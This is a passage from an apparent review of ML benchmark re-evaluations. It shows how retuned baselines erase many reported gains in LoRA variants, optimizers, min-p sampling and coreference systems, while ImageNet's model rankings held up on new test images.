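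Later work supported this explanation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from those that affect the output, and proposed a way to find the second kind. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using the tags on posts from question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. With these features, sparse autoencoders came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* for several sites, though they still did worse than prompting.

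This rebuttal also compares its method with a baseline tested under different conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which tested LoRA on 500 sampled concepts, but they tested their own method on concepts that had passed a filter. The filtered concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones, so LoRA might have scored higher too. The results are good evidence that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders match LoRA.

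### Other recent work on language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that tuning the baseline removes most of a reported gain. LoRA has many variants meant to improve on it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested many of them on text and image tasks and found that plain LoRA, with proper hyperparameters, matches or beats most of them. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tuned several hyperparameters together for each method and also concluded that plain LoRA may be enough.

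The same applies to optimizers for training language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 and found that tuning each one fairly removes most of the claimed speed-ups over AdamW, a common default. The best remaining speed-up fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights, the largest in the study. It's unknown whether it shrinks further for today's leading models, which are far larger.

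*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) isolates the effect of the tuning budget more directly. Min-p is a rule for choosing a language model's next word. It discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Its inventors reported better results than other rules on several benchmarks. The reanalysis tried many settings of each rule on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Min-p's advantage disappeared, as the best-of-many arithmetic predicts if the rules are equally good.

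Differences in model size can make comparisons misleading, as differences in tuning can. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reran systems that identify which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. When each system used the same small language model and kept its other settings, the newest led the oldest by 2.2 points on the standard dataset. When model size and search space were both controlled, the lead fell to 0.5 points.

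A baseline can also be too low because of how researchers run it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a reported gain from reinforcement learning that other researchers could not reproduce, because the original work had understated the model's score before that training.

### ImageNet's ranking on new photographs

Some published progress has held up under a demanding retest. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers on the same test images, often choosing settings by the test score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original steps for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. They then ran published models, unchanged, on the new images.

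Accuracy fell for every model, by about 10 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the order hardly changed, and the gaps between models grew slightly:

| Model | Original ImageNet images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Each point gained on the original ImageNet images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones, and each point gained on CIFAR-10 corresponded to 1.7. If later models had only adapted to the old test images, their gains should have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest new images. Very small leads were still unreliable, with PNASNet falling from first place to third and NASNet rising from fourth to first.

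The experiment rules out overfitting to the test set as an explanation, but it doesn't test for unequal tuning. The models kept their published weights, so a poorly trained AlexNet would do poorly on both sets of images. Still, AlexNet trails the best model by 28 points, which is far more than most gains from retuning elsewhere. On the graph benchmark PATTERN, by contrast, the ranking of models almost reversed on new graphs.

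### Which conditions go with illusory gains

Researchers often blame illusory gains on copied or untuned baselines, small test sets, many similar papers, and the lack of a shared leaderboard. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

The link between false gains and copied or untuned baselines has the best support, because experiments test it directly. When Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM, and when Musgrave and colleagues implemented the contrastive loss properly, most of the reported gap disappeared or reversed. The min-p study got the same result after equalising the number of settings. These experiments show that weak baselines produce false gains, but not how common weak baselines are. Ritzert's survey of graph papers and McGreivy and Hakim's figure of 79% provide estimates, each for one field.

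Small test sets make scores noisier, but none of these re-evaluations varied the size of the test set to measure the effect on false gains. Noise can't explain the largest false gains, because the LSTM's perplexity changed by only 0.4 between seeds and by almost 11 with better tuning. Small test sets are a good reason to distrust leads of a point or less, like those on Cora, but large leads can also be false.

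The idea that many similar papers cause illusory gains is mostly conjecture. One version is that repeated use makes a test set less reliable, but CIFAR-10 provides evidence against this. The dataset is small enough for almost anyone to tune on, yet the ranking of models held on new images. Another version is more plausible arithmetically, but none of these studies tested it. If a hundred groups try variants that are no better than the baseline, and only those that beat it by chance publish, then more groups will produce more false gains.

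The evidence that shared leaderboards help is only a correlation. Ritzert found fewer out-of-date baseline scores on the OGB datasets, which have a public leaderboard, but OGB also asks for the hyperparameters that researchers tried, and many of its datasets are larger. Sharing datasets is not enough to prevent bad baselines, since metric learning papers used the same three datasets for years and still copied them. Recommender papers, which used more than 20 datasets, most of them in only one or two papers, had the same problem. ImageNet's yearly competition with common rules may have helped, but ImageNet also differed from the other benchmarks in size and in how far apart its models were.

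### Borrowed recipes

A published gain can be useful even if the researchers who reported it were wrong about its cause. Retuned baselines often beat newer models by using techniques that newer papers introduced or spread, so the old models could not have reached the same scores when they were new.

The tuned LSTM uses two techniques from 2016. One shares the word vectors between the network's input and output. The other, variational dropout, switches off the same units at every word of a sequence. Melis and colleagues removed each in turn from their best LSTM, and its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2 without shared vectors and to 64.5 without variational dropout. The published scores of the newer networks were 65.4 and 64.0, so removing either technique left the LSTM roughly level with them. The RHN's published version already used both, so part of the improvement credited to its architecture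 came from those techniques.

In metric learning, the code for a 2019 paper froze some of the pretrained network's normalization settings during training. A comment in the code puts the benefit at 2 points on the bird dataset, but the paper doesn't mention it. Musgrave and colleagues used the same trick for every loss, including those from 2006. Tuned graph networks also borrow techniques, as GNN+ does with random-walk positional encodings, which are common in graph transformers.

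Being wrong about which part of a new method helped may not matter much to someone who only wants a good model, because copying the whole method includes the useful technique. It matters more to researchers who build on the part that did nothing. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if a new loss doesn't work better, a theory of why it does is explaining an improvement that doesn't exist.

The argument also fails for several of the fields above. McGreivy and Hakim's stronger baselines were standard numerical methods, and the simple recommenders needed only a proper search over their own settings. Neither used anything from the neural papers they were compared with. The other sampling rules caught up with min-p without anything new, once they were given as many trials.
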